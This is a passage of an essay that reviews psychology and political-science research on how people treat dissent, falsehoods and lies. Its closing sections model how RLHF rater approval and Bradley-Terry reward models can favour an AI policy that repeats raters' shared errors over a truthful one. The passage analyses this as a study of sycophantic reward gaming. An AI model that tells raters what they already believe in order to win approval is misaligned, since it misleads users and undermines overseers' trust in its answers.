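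Compared with this third group, people who had read about four experts were 15 points more confident, on a scale of 100, that the economy would improve, and people who had read about one expert four times were 13 points more confident. Repetition reduced the lone pessimist's influence almost as much as three additional experts did.

The result was similar when the articles were essays by students, who had no means of checking the claims. This makes it less likely that participants were assuming several journalists would only cite the same expert if he was particularly good. In another experiment, participants were first asked which articles they would find more believable, and half chose articles that each cited a different source over articles that all cited the same one. Even among these people, the effects of the two kinds of agreement (20 and 14 points) did not differ reliably.

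The exception was a report that a bear had appeared on a school campus. Several independent witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but several articles that relied on one witness raised it by only 4. People understand that one witness is still a single source however many reporters quote them, but they seem less aware that the same is true of an expert.

In some studies, adults are less easily misled. Pillai and Fazio's *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* cites work by Connor Desai and colleagues in which people were more confident when the sources were independent. Buchsbaum and her co-authors mention a study in which even six-year-olds believed one person with several independent informants over several people who all relied on one informant. Four-year-olds had no clear preference.

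Three experiments by Pillai and Fazio, with 718 participants, suggest that repetition can make a claim seem truer regardless of how many people repeat it. Participants read news headlines several times, sometimes from one social media user and sometimes from several, and later judged how true they were. Repetition made the headlines seem truer, and the number of users made no difference. Pillai and Fazio think this is because people find familiar ideas easier to take in and mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

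A listener might therefore distrust the dissenting juror without treating her dissent as either evidence or an offence. If the listener has often heard that memory is like a recording and has never heard anyone deny it, the denial will sound less true simply because it is unfamiliar. An experimenter could easily mistake this effect for loyalty to the group. To rule out familiarity, the experimenter could let participants hear both claims equally often before telling them what the majority believes.

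### Distrust and the feeling of being deceived

People can distrust a dissenter without feeling deceived by her, because feeling deceived requires thinking that she means to mislead. In these experiments, children decided whom to ask about a modi, students rated one another's palates, and adults predicted the course of an economy. None of the researchers asked whether participants felt that someone had tried to mislead them, or whether they were angry about it.

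When Einav asked the children to explain their choices, their answers included "Because they're lying". She counted it in the same category as "don't know", so we can't tell from her results how common it was or which puppets the children meant. Even if we could, the answer would be hard to interpret, because children of that age often call an honest mistake a lie.

Listeners are quickest to suspect a lie when the truth seems obvious to them. If someone denies that there is a bear in plain view, a listener can look for herself. But a juror who is certain that memory works like a recording can't settle the question by looking. People probably accuse accurate dissenters of deceit most often when they are sure of something they can't check.

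## When one's own side says what is false

Suppose a jury has split into two camps, and a juror who wants a conviction says the witness picked out the defendant at once. Everyone has seen the film of the line-up, in which the witness hesitated for two minutes. The jurors who want an acquittal will object. If the others who want a conviction say nothing, they may have convinced themselves that the film shows something else, they may think the statement is close enough, or they may know it is false and not mind. Most research on such cases concerns American politics, where these explanations are hard to tell apart.

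### A lie that everybody can see through

Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, distinguish two kinds of political lie. A *special-access lie* is about something the speaker is in a better position to know than anyone else, such as Bill Clinton's denial that he had sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky. The speaker hopes nobody will find out. A *common-knowledge lie* is about public facts, and in the clearest cases the speaker knows the listeners know it is false. One of their examples is Donald Trump's claim to have won the biggest electoral college victory since Ronald Reagan. A politician who tells such a lie is openly defying the rule against lying.

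Hahl and his co-authors suggest that voters who feel cheated by the establishment may like a politician who lies openly. His lies make him unacceptable to the people who enforce the rules, which makes his claim to side with those they ignore more credible.

They invented a college election to test this away from real politics. In January 2017, they had 424 people rank paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and told them that their choices revealed one of two personality types, which were actually assigned at random. The two candidates, one of each type, disagreed about banning alcohol on campus. The candidate who supported the ban cited research by two professors linking alcohol on campus to sexual assault. His opponent replied that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. In one version this was true, but in the other, participants knew that a journal had published it, and the opponent added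 that the professors had "a radical feminist agenda".

The experimenters also varied whether the opponent's group had a grievance. In one version, the candidate who supported the ban, a member of the group in power, had ignored a student who needed help with financial aid. In the other, he had quietly taken the student's case to the dean. In a second experiment, with 400 people, the opponent belonged to the established group, whose grievance was that the college administration favoured newcomers. Participants in the opponent's own group rated how authentic he was, from 1 to 7, as follows.

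| | He told the truth | He lied and insulted the professors |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, grievance | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| First experiment, no grievance | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| Second experiment, grievance | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| Second experiment, no grievance | 4.72 | 3.68 |

When there was no grievance, even people of his own type rated him about a point less authentic when he lied, so being on the same side was not enough to excuse him. When there was a grievance, they rated him more authentic when he lied, by 1.93 points in the first experiment and 0.51 in the second. Participants of the other type never found him more authentic for lying. The pattern was similar among men and women, and among Trump and Clinton voters, although these subgroups were small.

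His statement about the journal was false and insincere, and it contradicted what everybody knew. Whether people dislike falsity, insincerity or dissent, it should have counted against him. But participants were rating authenticity, and people can be angry with a man they find authentic. The lie also always came with the insult, so the insult may have caused much of the effect. To separate the two, an experimenter would need one candidate who lies politely and another who insults the professors while telling the truth.

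### "True" without evidence

In *When Truth Trumps Facts*, Kim, Hahl and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to real politicians in a series of online surveys. Participants read a divisive statement together with a note that independent fact-checkers had found it inaccurate. They rated how true the statement was and how far it was based on objective evidence, and said whether it was more important for it to rest on evidence or to send the right message about American priorities.

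*Flexible Morals*, a summary from Rice Business, where Kim works, gives average ratings from five surveys about Trump. His supporters rated the statements 3.65 out of 7 for evidence and 5.2 for truth. Other participants rated them about 2.75 for evidence and 2.2 for truth. The two groups differed by about 0.9 points on evidence and 3 points on truth.

A Biden voter explained what "true" might mean here. Biden had said, wrongly, that COVID-19 vaccines stop people from spreading the disease. The voter knew that no vaccine can completely do this, but thought Biden was right to use strong language in a crisis to encourage people to do their duty. Kim and his co-authors call this *moral flexibility*, in contrast to *factual flexibility*, which is mistaking an inaccurate statement for an accurate one.

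Democrats and Republicans both changed their standards to suit the speaker. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote that police brutality was a leading cause of death for young men "across the board", Democrats gave more weight to the message than Republicans did. The reverse was true when the speaker was a Republican.

But the ratings don't prove that supporters knew the statements were false. Their 3.65 for evidence is near the middle of the scale, and a supporter who thought a politician had little evidence but happened to be right could give a low rating for evidence and a high one for truth without excusing anything. The choice between evidence and message is more informative, though people may choose whichever standard fits a verdict they have already reached. *Study reveals voter moral justifications for politicians' misstatements* (2024), a university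 press release, adds that the measures were new and the samples were not nationally representative.

Accounts of these surveys also differ on their most important case, Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Kim, Hahl and colleagues, in *For many Americans, facts are less important than deep moral “truths”* (2024), present it as another example of moral flexibility, because many supporters felt it expressed a deeper truth about their disenfranchisement. The press release calls it an exception. In a 2021 survey, people who had voted for Trump in 2016 were more likely to say that the claim rested on objective evidence than on subjective impressions. Those who sincerely believed this weren't excusing a claim they knew was false.

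### When people agree that the claim is false

*The Moral Psychology of Misinformation* (Effron and Helgason, 2022) reviews experiments that avoid this problem because the participants themselves said the claims were false. It describes three things that make people condemn such claims less.

Partisanship can make people more lenient towards falsehoods. In 2017, Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that the crowd at Trump's inauguration was the largest in history. Among Americans who correctly said that this was false, Trump's supporters considered it less unethical to say than his opponents did. Democrats are also more lenient towards falsehoods that suit them. Partisans may apply lower standards to their own side, or they may judge the *gist* of a claim, meaning its general idea. If the gist of Spicer's claim was that Trump was popular, a supporter could believe the gist and still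 know that the crowd had been smaller than others.

Imagination can have a similar effect. In several experiments, half the participants imagined how a false claim could have been true or might become true. For example, the Trump administration had suggested that more people would have come to the inauguration in better weather. Those who did so were not reliably better or worse at telling fact from fiction, but they considered the falsehood less unethical, were less inclined to punish the speaker, and were more willing to share the claim. These effects were larger when the claim suited their politics.

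Effron and Helgason again explain this by the gist. In their example, someone says that guns kill 500 Americans a day, about four times the real number. A listener who imagines that the number may rise to 500 doesn't come to believe that it is 500 now, but she may be more impressed by the general idea that guns kill many Americans. Since that idea is true, a listener who forgives the speaker may still care about truth but be too relaxed about numbers. This excuse would not work if the gist were also false.

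The third factor is repetition. Experimenters showed participants invented news headlines labelled as false, and participants correctly identified them as false. If they had seen a headline earlier in the experiment, they thought it less unethical to publish or share, and they were less inclined to criticise an acquaintance who shared it. Effron and Helgason think that people feel a flash of anger when they first see a false headline, and that seeing it again dulls the anger. Asking participants to rely on reason instead of emotion weakened the effect of repetition, as this explanation predicts, but did not significantly weaken the effect of imagination.

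Repetition made participants more lenient whichever party a headline favoured. But outside the laboratory, people see more of the falsehoods that favour their own side, so they can get more used to them. This makes it harder to tell whether their anger follows shared belief. If everyone around a listener keeps repeating a false claim, it may stop annoying her even though she knows it is false and feels no loyalty to the people repeating it. A new falsehood would annoy her more, and an observer could easily conclude that she objects only to what her group doesn't believe.

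In all these experiments, condemnation weakened but did not disappear. The results show that people's reaction to a falsehood depends on more than knowing it is false, though they may still care a good deal that it is.

### Speaking facts and speaking beliefs

Supporters may also think there is nothing to excuse. If a voter takes honesty to mean saying what one believes, which Lewandowsky and colleagues call "belief-speaking", then a politician who sincerely states a falsehood is being honest by that voter's standard.

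Lewandowsky and his co-authors measured how common belief-speaking and fact-speaking were in four million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2011 and 2022. They scored each tweet separately for its similarity to words typical of belief-speaking, such as "feel", "guess" and "suppose", and to words typical of fact-speaking, such as "analyze", "evidence" and "evaluate". The method compares meanings, so a tweet can score highly without containing any of these words. They then assessed the news sites that the tweets linked to, using trustworthiness ratings out of 100 from the company NewsGuard.

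Fact-speaking and belief-speaking both became considerably more common in both parties after Trump's election in 2016. In both parties, tweets with more fact-speaking linked to more trustworthy sites. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief-speaking was associated with a 12.8-point drop in the linked site's trustworthiness rating, but there was no such association among Democrats.

The scores measure wording, and a politician can write "I feel" about something he doesn't believe. NewsGuard also rates whole sites without checking each article. Most importantly, as Lewandowsky and his co-authors acknowledge, the tweets show what politicians say, not how voters react. The experiments by Huttunen and Lewandowsky come closer to showing voters' reactions. In them, a sincerity outlook made people more tolerant, but lying still counted against the politician.

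The belief-speaking explanation also fits poorly with the one Hahl and his co-authors propose. Voters who forgive a politician for being sincere must think he believes what he says, while those who admire him for openly breaking the rules must know that he doesn't. A voter could forgive Trump's claim that vaccines cause autism as sincere and admire his boast about the electoral college as open rule-breaking, but couldn't react in both ways to the same statement. In a survey after the 2016 election, Hahl and his co-authors found that most Trump supporters didn't believe his claim that the Chinese had invented the concept of climate change. The supporters also rated him as significantly more authentic than sincere. So for some voters, a politician's appeal does not depend on his believing what he says.

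### Partisans who don't think the claim is false

The newspaper experiments by Galak and Critcher, described earlier, also show how often partisans dispute the facts. Their model compares people one standard deviation to the left of political neutrality with people one standard deviation to the right. On average over the two parties, people on the politician's side rated the claim about 1.2 points more likely to be true, on the scale from −3 to +3, than people on the other side. They were also more inclined to think he believed it.

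The model predicts the following ratings of how justifiable the claim was, with beliefs about its truth and the politician's sincerity held at their averages.

| | Rated by his own side | Rated by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Republican politician | −0.13 | −0.94 |
| Democratic politician | −0.22 | −0.75 |

The remaining difference is 0.81 points for the Republican and 0.53 for the Democrat, so partisans disagree about the ethics as well as the facts. However, ratings of their own side's falsehoods are still slightly below zero, so these participants were closer to indifferent than approving. Some of the remaining difference may come from beliefs about the facts that a single seven-point rating doesn't capture.

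Partisans were most lenient about false claims that support a party policy, such as a claim about how raising the minimum wage affects jobs. They were less lenient when a politician invented details of his own past or used a falsehood to keep eligible voters from voting. This last kind of falsehood also helps the party win, so participants weren't simply accepting whatever helps their side.

Galak and Critcher explain this with two kinds of trust. A politician who says something false loses some general trustworthiness even with his own side. But a false claim in support of a policy also suggests that his side can rely on him, a quality they call *partisan trustworthiness*. This resembles the idea that people judge potential partners by their lies, except that here the lie can make the partner look better.

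Bertram Gawronski and two colleagues offer more support for the view that partisans are mostly mistaken about the facts. Dolan (2023), in *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility, study suggests*, describes their four experiments, in which 2,423 Democrats and Republicans read 60 headlines, some true and some false, with some favouring each party. Participants were fairly good at judging whether the headlines were true, but they also tended to accept those that suited their side and reject those that didn't. Gawronski found little evidence that this bias came from wishful thinking, and blames overconfidence. In one experiment, people who thought they were better than others at recognising false news showed a stronger political bias.

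When participants decided which headlines they would share, however, the truth of the headlines made no difference. It seems more likely that many of them hadn't thought about accuracy than that they didn't care about it. In the last experiment, participants who first had to judge whether a headline was accurate were less likely to share false ones, especially those that favoured their own side. If they had been knowingly spreading useful falsehoods, the question shouldn't have changed much.

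People can also believe what isn't true without being overconfident. Nobody can check most of what they believe about science or distant events, so everyone has to decide whom to trust. A conservative who thinks universities and newspapers are hostile to people like her has some reason to doubt what they report and to prefer sources that share her values. If those sources mislead her, she may reason sensibly from what she heard and still end up with false beliefs. This would also explain why Republicans who know more about science are more likely to reject climate science, since they may know better which authorities their side trusts.

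On this view, a voter who ignores a fact-check respects the truth as much as anyone else. She thinks the fact-checker is wrong, and if she is angry about being misled, she will be angry with him. But her anger doesn't track truth in the sense used here, because it would change when her trusted sources changed their minds, even if nothing else had. To find out whether she also responds to evidence, researchers would have to show her that a trusted source was wrong about something she could check, and see whether she trusted it less.

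This argument is a good reason not to take every popular falsehood as a sign that people don't care about truth. It does less to explain why Effron and Helgason's participants were more lenient toward a claim from their own side even when they accepted that it was false.

### Whether people mean what they say in surveys

All this assumes that people tell researchers what they believe. They may instead give an answer they don't believe to show loyalty to their side, which is called *expressive responding*. A Trump supporter who tells a pollster that the inauguration crowd was the largest ever might know that it wasn't.

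Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, tested this shortly after the inauguration. They showed people unlabelled photographs of Trump's crowd and the obviously larger crowd at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration, and asked which showed more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the emptier picture, compared with 3% of Clinton voters. The figure was 26% among highly educated Trump supporters, probably because more of them had followed the controversy and recognised the photographs. It is hard to believe that the Trump voters who chose the emptier picture saw more people in it. The Clinton voters who chose it had no loyalty to show, so presumably a few people answer carelessly or as a joke. Ross and Levy, in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years later and found a smaller effect in the same direction.

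When shown the photographs, some people denied what they could see, but most Trump voters didn't. Someone who can't check a claim has less need to pretend, because she can sincerely believe it.

Another test is to pay for correct answers. In separate experiments in 2015, Bullock and colleagues and Prior, Sood and Khanna found that payment significantly narrowed the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. If people know the right answer but give a loyal one, payment gives them a reason to stop. However, it also gives them a reason to think harder, and someone who had answered with the first thing that came to mind may realise that she never believed it. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show how many of the original answers were insincere. A gap that persists doesn't show that everybody is sincere either, since turning down money is an even stronger way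 to show loyalty.

Claims of fraud in the 2020 election seem to be mostly sincere. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested for insincerity by urging some respondents to be honest, letting some express related feelings in a separate answer, and letting some bet on predictions that followed from the claim of fraud. They also used a *list experiment*, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and only some lists include the sensitive statement. If people agreed with an average of 2.0 statements without it and 2.3 with it, about 30% would agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody would have had to admit it.

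None of these methods revealed much expressive responding. Nearly everyone who said that fraud had decided the election appeared to believe it, but only about half were confident, while the others found it plausible. The later version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), adds a third way of encouraging honesty and reaches the same conclusion. Lewandowsky and his co-authors report that in August 2023 around 70% of Republican voters still questioned Biden's victory, and more than half of these thought there was solid evidence against it.

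A 2025 study by Nisbet, Garrett and Bond, described in Northwestern University's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, also suggests that people mean what they say. The researchers surveyed the same Americans eight times during and after the 2020 election season. They included false claims they had made up, some critical of the respondent's own side and some critical of the other. Respondents tended to report similar levels of belief in both kinds, whereas people who only wanted to support their side should have claimed to believe many more of those about the other side.

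The evidence on the economy is less consistent. Republicans and Democrats both say the economy is doing better when their own party is in power, but McGrath (2017) found that their economic behaviour didn't seem to follow these opinions, which casts doubt on whether the opinions are sincere. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports evidence that the partisan differences in opinion after the 2024 election may have been sincere.

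*Expressive Survey Responding*, a review of this research, calls the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political questions "limited and ambiguous". It also offers another reason why experimenters can often get people to drop a convenient claim. People may use such claims as interchangeable justifications for an allegiance that hardly changes. A voter shown evidence that there was no fraud in Georgia may accept it, then say that the newspapers were biased and keep supporting the politician who misinformed her, no angrier with him than before.

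## Whether people choose the truth when nobody else is watching

A voter who forgives a politician's falsehood may be supporting her party, and a student who marks down an accurate wine taster may be trying to impress other students. Without those motives, they might care more about the truth, or they might not care about it at all. The best-known attempt to find out is a thought experiment.

### The experience machine

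In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, thinking she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse such a life, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it.

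The user of the machine is wrong about nearly everything she thinks she is doing, but she will never find out, and her mistake will never harm her or cause conflict with her neighbours. If people still don't want to be in her position, they seem to object to the illusion itself.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. It works only if most people would refuse to plug in, and if the best explanation is that they care about reality, not that they fear the machine would break down or would miss their children. Even then, caring about reality isn't quite the same as caring about true beliefs. A user who knew she was in the machine would have few false beliefs, but the novel she wrote and the friend she made there would be just as unreal.

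Dan Weijers reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) preferred reality when he gave them Nozick's case. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused to plug in ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might not work. Some mentioned their responsibilities to others, although Nozick had stipulated that the others could plug in too.

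### Waking up in the machine

People also tend to prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes research in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. When offered a swap, only about 10% accepted, though about half had probably received the one they liked less. People who refuse Nozick's machine may be similarly attached to the life they have.

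De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the choice: he asked students to imagine that they had lived their whole life in an experience machine and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% wanted to leave when he told them nothing about their real life, 13% when he told them they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when he told them they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they know, real or not, and that their refusal of Nozick's machine is no evidence that they value contact with reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as a possible cause.

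However, if attachment to the status quo were the whole explanation, about 84% should have stayed in the machine when the choice was reversed, matching the share who kept their existing life in the original. Only 46% stayed when De Brigard said nothing about life outside, and 59% stayed when he said it would be nothing like the life they knew. The others had some reason to leave, though it may only have been curiosity. The groups were also small, at about 24 students each, so one student's choice shifts a result by about four percentage points.

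Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard made the bias favour the machine instead of removing it. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, summarises a different objection from Basil Smith, that a person who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows and it isn't irrational to want to keep them.

### Advice for a stranger

Weijers therefore asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had occurred in the machine. The machine was the choice of 54.5% of students, compared with 16% in Nozick's version. Weijers attributes 12 points of the difference to dividing Boris's past equally, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to removing other distractions from the story. Even if the first two changes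 both worked by reducing status quo bias, that bias would explain only 24 of about 40 points.

But Boris would also be much happier in the machine, so someone who values both reality and pleasure could still recommend it. Rowland gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality.

Participants couldn't answer that it made no difference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious mistake. The missing option probably doesn't change the conclusion. If all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent and picked at random, about eight of those who chose reality would have been indifferent too, leaving 65 out of 81, or 80%, who preferred it. Indifferent people might all have chosen reality because it sounds more respectable, but when Rowland asked participants to explain their choice, only one of the 73 who chose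 reality said that it made no difference. The result still doesn't show how strongly they preferred reality, because Boris gave up nothing by choosing it.

In two later surveys by Weijers, people chose for themselves, and the machine offered a far more enjoyable life. In the second, all the participant's family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

| Choice | People asked | Chose reality |
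|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 79 | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown | About 24 | 54% |
| Already in the machine, real life in Monaco | About 24 | 50% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison | About 24 | 13% |
| For Boris, happier in the machine | About 80 | 45% |
| For Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| For oneself, happier in the machine | 140 | 58% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 32% |

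Weijers takes the last two rows to mean that we care more about people than about reality. But in both surveys the machine would have simulated improved versions of the participant's family and friends, and she would never have noticed the difference. Participants who refused only when their real friends were outside evidently wanted more than the experience of friendship, unless they refused out of guilt about leaving, which Weijers had asked them to ignore. So the value many people place on reality seems to depend on who else is there.

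Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, also reports that in the first survey, people who scored higher for closed-mindedness were more willing to enter the machine. One of the three questions behind this score was whether they get irritated when one person disagrees with what everyone else in a group believes. This is only weak evidence that people who dislike dissent care less about reality, because the other two questions weren't about irritation with dissenters, and Weijers tried many variables without correcting for the chance that some would appear to matter by luck.

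### Preferring not to know

People often avoid information that would upset them. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) found that most people would rather not know about bad events in their own future. This doesn't show that they would accept being deceived about those events.

An experiment in *Ignorance is Bliss* (2021) shows the difference. Participants could keep £3.50 or exchange it for a ball in a closed box, worth £10 if it was red and nothing if it was blue. Those who kept the money could then find out what they would have earned. To keep the box closed, they had to type a password, so nobody could remain ignorant by doing nothing.

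A participant who keeps the box closed forms no false belief about the ball, because she knows that she doesn't know its color. If the experimenter told her it was blue when it was red, she would have a false belief that she hadn't chosen and couldn't allow for. Similarly, a patient who doesn't want to hear her test results can still make a will in case they are bad. If her doctor falsely tells her she is healthy, she may not make one, and she could be furious when she finds out.

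The experience machine is an unusual mixture of the two, because the user agrees to be deceived and then forgets agreeing. People who refuse it turn down a deception they could have had on their own terms. Their refusal is therefore better evidence of an aversion to false belief than a willingness to open the box, which might come only from curiosity.

### Chatbot answers that people know are false

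*Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) reports four experiments in which 300 American online workers saw pairs of answers from ChatGPT and said which they preferred. Each participant judged five pairs.

In the first experiment, the two answers had the same text, but in one, true statements were bold and underlined and false ones were crossed out in grey. Opinions and other non-factual sentences stayed plain. Participants chose the unmarked answer 60% of the time. In the second experiment, they also had to say afterwards whether a particular sentence was true, false or neither, with only their chosen version in view. If they got it wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. With this added task, they chose the unmarked answer 51% of the time.

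The other two experiments were about recent events that ChatGPT didn't know about. The instructions told participants that one answer admitted this and the other confidently gave false information. Participants chose the false answer 69.6% of the time, and 68% of the time when they were then asked about its truth.

Participants' stated values were quite different from their choices. In the last experiment, they rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at an average of 4.8 out of 5, and the importance of it providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare them to people who believe in healthy food but eat junk food.

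The first pair of experiments provides little evidence about whether people choose the truth, because both answers contained the same falsehoods and anyone who had seen the marked version already knew where those falsehoods were. Participants commented that the unmarked version looked neater. The marked version became somewhat more popular when people expected a question that the marks would help them answer. Similarly, the children who had agreed with a mistaken majority still chose the longest strip for their bridge.

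The preference for a confident falsehood is more surprising, but there are several reasons to be careful with it:

- The paper contradicts itself about the third experiment. The text says that participants chose the false answer 247 times and the admission of ignorance 108 times, while a breakdown by gender gives these totals the other way round. The text and the breakdown agree on the direction of the result in the fourth experiment.
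- The statistical tests treat five choices by one person as if five people had made them. If each person had always chosen the same way, the 60% in the first experiment would no longer be statistically significant, though the preference for false answers would be.
- Participants hadn't asked the questions and had no use for the answers. An admission of ignorance is useful mainly because it tells a person to look elsewhere, and these participants had nothing to look for.
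- Nobody was deceived. Participants knew which answer was false, so they may have been choosing the more interesting text, as one might choose a novel over a blank page.

The experiments suggest that many people will choose an answer they know is false when nothing depends on it and it is better in some other way. They don't show that people like being misled. The wide gap between participants' choices and their stated values could also mean that some misunderstood the task.

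### Messages written to be true

In *Truth over falsehood*, Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with a total of 4,607 participants and found the opposite preference. People wrote the messages in two of the experiments, and the language model GPT-3.5 wrote them in the other two (Setionago, 2026, *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*). The messages were meant either to persuade readers of a claim or to attract as much attention as possible. Some writers had to use information they believed to be true, some had to use information they believed to be false, and the rest could write what they liked.

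Other participants rated the messages without any other information about them. They found the messages written to be true more persuasive and more interesting, and were more willing to share them. The false messages often made them believe the claim less. Writers who were free to choose mostly kept to the truth, and when they were less truthful to attract attention, readers were no more willing to share their messages.

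These readers, unlike the participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, had to judge for themselves what was true. But a message counted as "true" here if its writer believed it. If writers and readers shared most of their beliefs, a message written to be true would usually agree with what its readers already thought, and they might have preferred it for that reason. The experiments therefore can't separate truth from shared belief. Setionago also reports that readers shared messages mainly because the messages evoked positive emotions and encouraged social interaction.

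This may help explain why truth does worse elsewhere. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, tracked about 126,000 news stories on Twitter and found that false ones spread farther and faster than true ones. Yet people can usually tell the two apart to some extent. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments with 194,438 participants, who rated true news as more accurate than false news by an average of 1.12 standard deviations. If people share whatever moves them, true messages will spread widely only where they are also more moving. Fay and his co-authors instead point to the small group of users who spread most online misinformation, and suspect the design of the platforms.

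### What the truth is worth to people

Rowland's participants provide the best evidence that people value truth, or at least reality, for its own sake. They chose reality for Boris even though it would make him no happier and he would never know the difference. But this preference seems modest, since about half of Weijers's students recommended the machine for the sake of a much happier life.

Truth matters more to people when they need it for something, and perhaps when it concerns someone they love. A person who doesn't mind a false answer about a distant event might be horrified to learn that her husband only pretends to like her, even if she has been perfectly happy. Her stronger reaction may come from need rather than love, because she has also built her life around the marriage and has plans that depend on it.

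A better test would let participants pay a few cents in private for small truths that are of no use to anyone. They could pay either to have a false belief corrected or to learn something equally interesting about which they had no belief. Curiosity would give them a reason to pay in both cases, so consistently paying more for the correction would show that they also mind being wrong.

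## What a reward learned from these judgments favours

Even raters who value truth for its own sake can only reward answers that seem true to them. Like other listeners, a rater usually can't check an answer, so she compares it with what she already believes. If the two conflict, she may well mark the answer as deceptive rather than mistaken, because she has few signs of whether an AI system is sincere and may assume it had the facts.

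### A hundred questions

Suppose raters judge a system's answers to 100 questions, and the shared belief is right on 90 of them and wrong on 10. Every rater believes the truth about the 90. On each of the other 10, a rater has some evidence of her own and knows the truth with probability q, and otherwise she holds the shared belief. She approves of an answer if it matches her belief.

A *policy* is the rule that a system follows in choosing its answers. A truthful policy wins approval on all 90 of the easy questions, but on the other 10 only from raters who know better. A conformist policy, which always repeats the shared belief, loses only those raters. The average number of approvals is

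truthful policy: 90 + 10q

conformist policy: 90 + 10(1 − q) = 100 − 10q.

The two policies score the same when q = 1/2, and the conformist policy scores higher when q is below that. If q is 0.2, the truthful policy scores 92 and the conformist policy 98, although the truthful policy is 100% accurate and the conformist policy 90%. For the claim that memory works like a video camera, q would be at most 0.37 among raters who resemble the people Simons and Chabris surveyed.

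Fewer shared errors would narrow the gap but not reverse it. If the shared belief were wrong on only one question in 100, the scores at q = 0.2 would be 99.2 and 99.8. A developer who looked only at approval would think both systems were excellent and slightly prefer the wrong one.

This assumes that the answer doesn't change the rater's mind. A truthful answer can include evidence, and then q should be the probability that she believes the truth after reading it. If 20 raters in 100 already believe the truth, the answer has to persuade 30 of the other 80, or 37.5%, to do as well as a conformist one. The findings Mercier reports suggest this is possible when the evidence is easy to follow, but a conformist answer can include arguments too.

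Better-informed raters don't fully solve the problem either. If q is 0.9 on five of the disputed questions and 0.3 on the other five, an average of 0.6, the truthful policy now scores 90 + 4.5 + 1.5 = 96, beating the conformist policy's 94. But a policy that tells the truth on the five questions where most raters know it, and repeats the error on the other five, scores 90 + 4.5 + 3.5 = 98. If a system can learn to tell the two groups of questions apart, training will favour this mixed policy.

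### From choices to scores

In RLHF, raters usually compare two answers instead of approving of one. To turn their choices into scores, developers commonly use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a version of it. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

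Equal scores give a probability of one half. Solving for the difference in scores gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If 80% of raters prefer the answer that repeats a shared error and 20% prefer the correction, the learned reward is higher for the error by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. With a 60/40 split, it would be higher by about 0.41. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, since adding 5 to both would leave every preference probability the same.

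The model assumes that all the judgments come from one person who usually picks the better answer and sometimes makes a mistake. It therefore counts the judgments of the 20% who know better as mistakes. The reward model cannot distinguish a rater who has read the research on memory from one who clicked on the wrong answer by accident.

If 80% of people favour one answer, a system trained to maximise its score will give that answer every time, unless developers limit how far training can change it.

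### Why more raters don't help

Using more raters from the same population makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't change the gap itself. With ten raters, the split might by chance be 60/40. With 10,000, it will be very close to 80/20, and the gap in scores very close to 1.39.

If developers combine the ratings by majority vote, the result gets worse. At q = 0.2, a single rater has a 20% chance of knowing the truth about a disputed question. The chance that at least three out of five raters know it is

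10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6%. With a panel of five deciding each question, the truthful policy would score 90.6 and the conformist policy 99.4. Because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, voting removes most of the minority's correct answers.

Additional raters would help if they had evidence the others lacked, as specialists might.

### Reporting what one knows

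A developer might try to avoid this problem by training a system specifically to report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, why this approach has the same problem.

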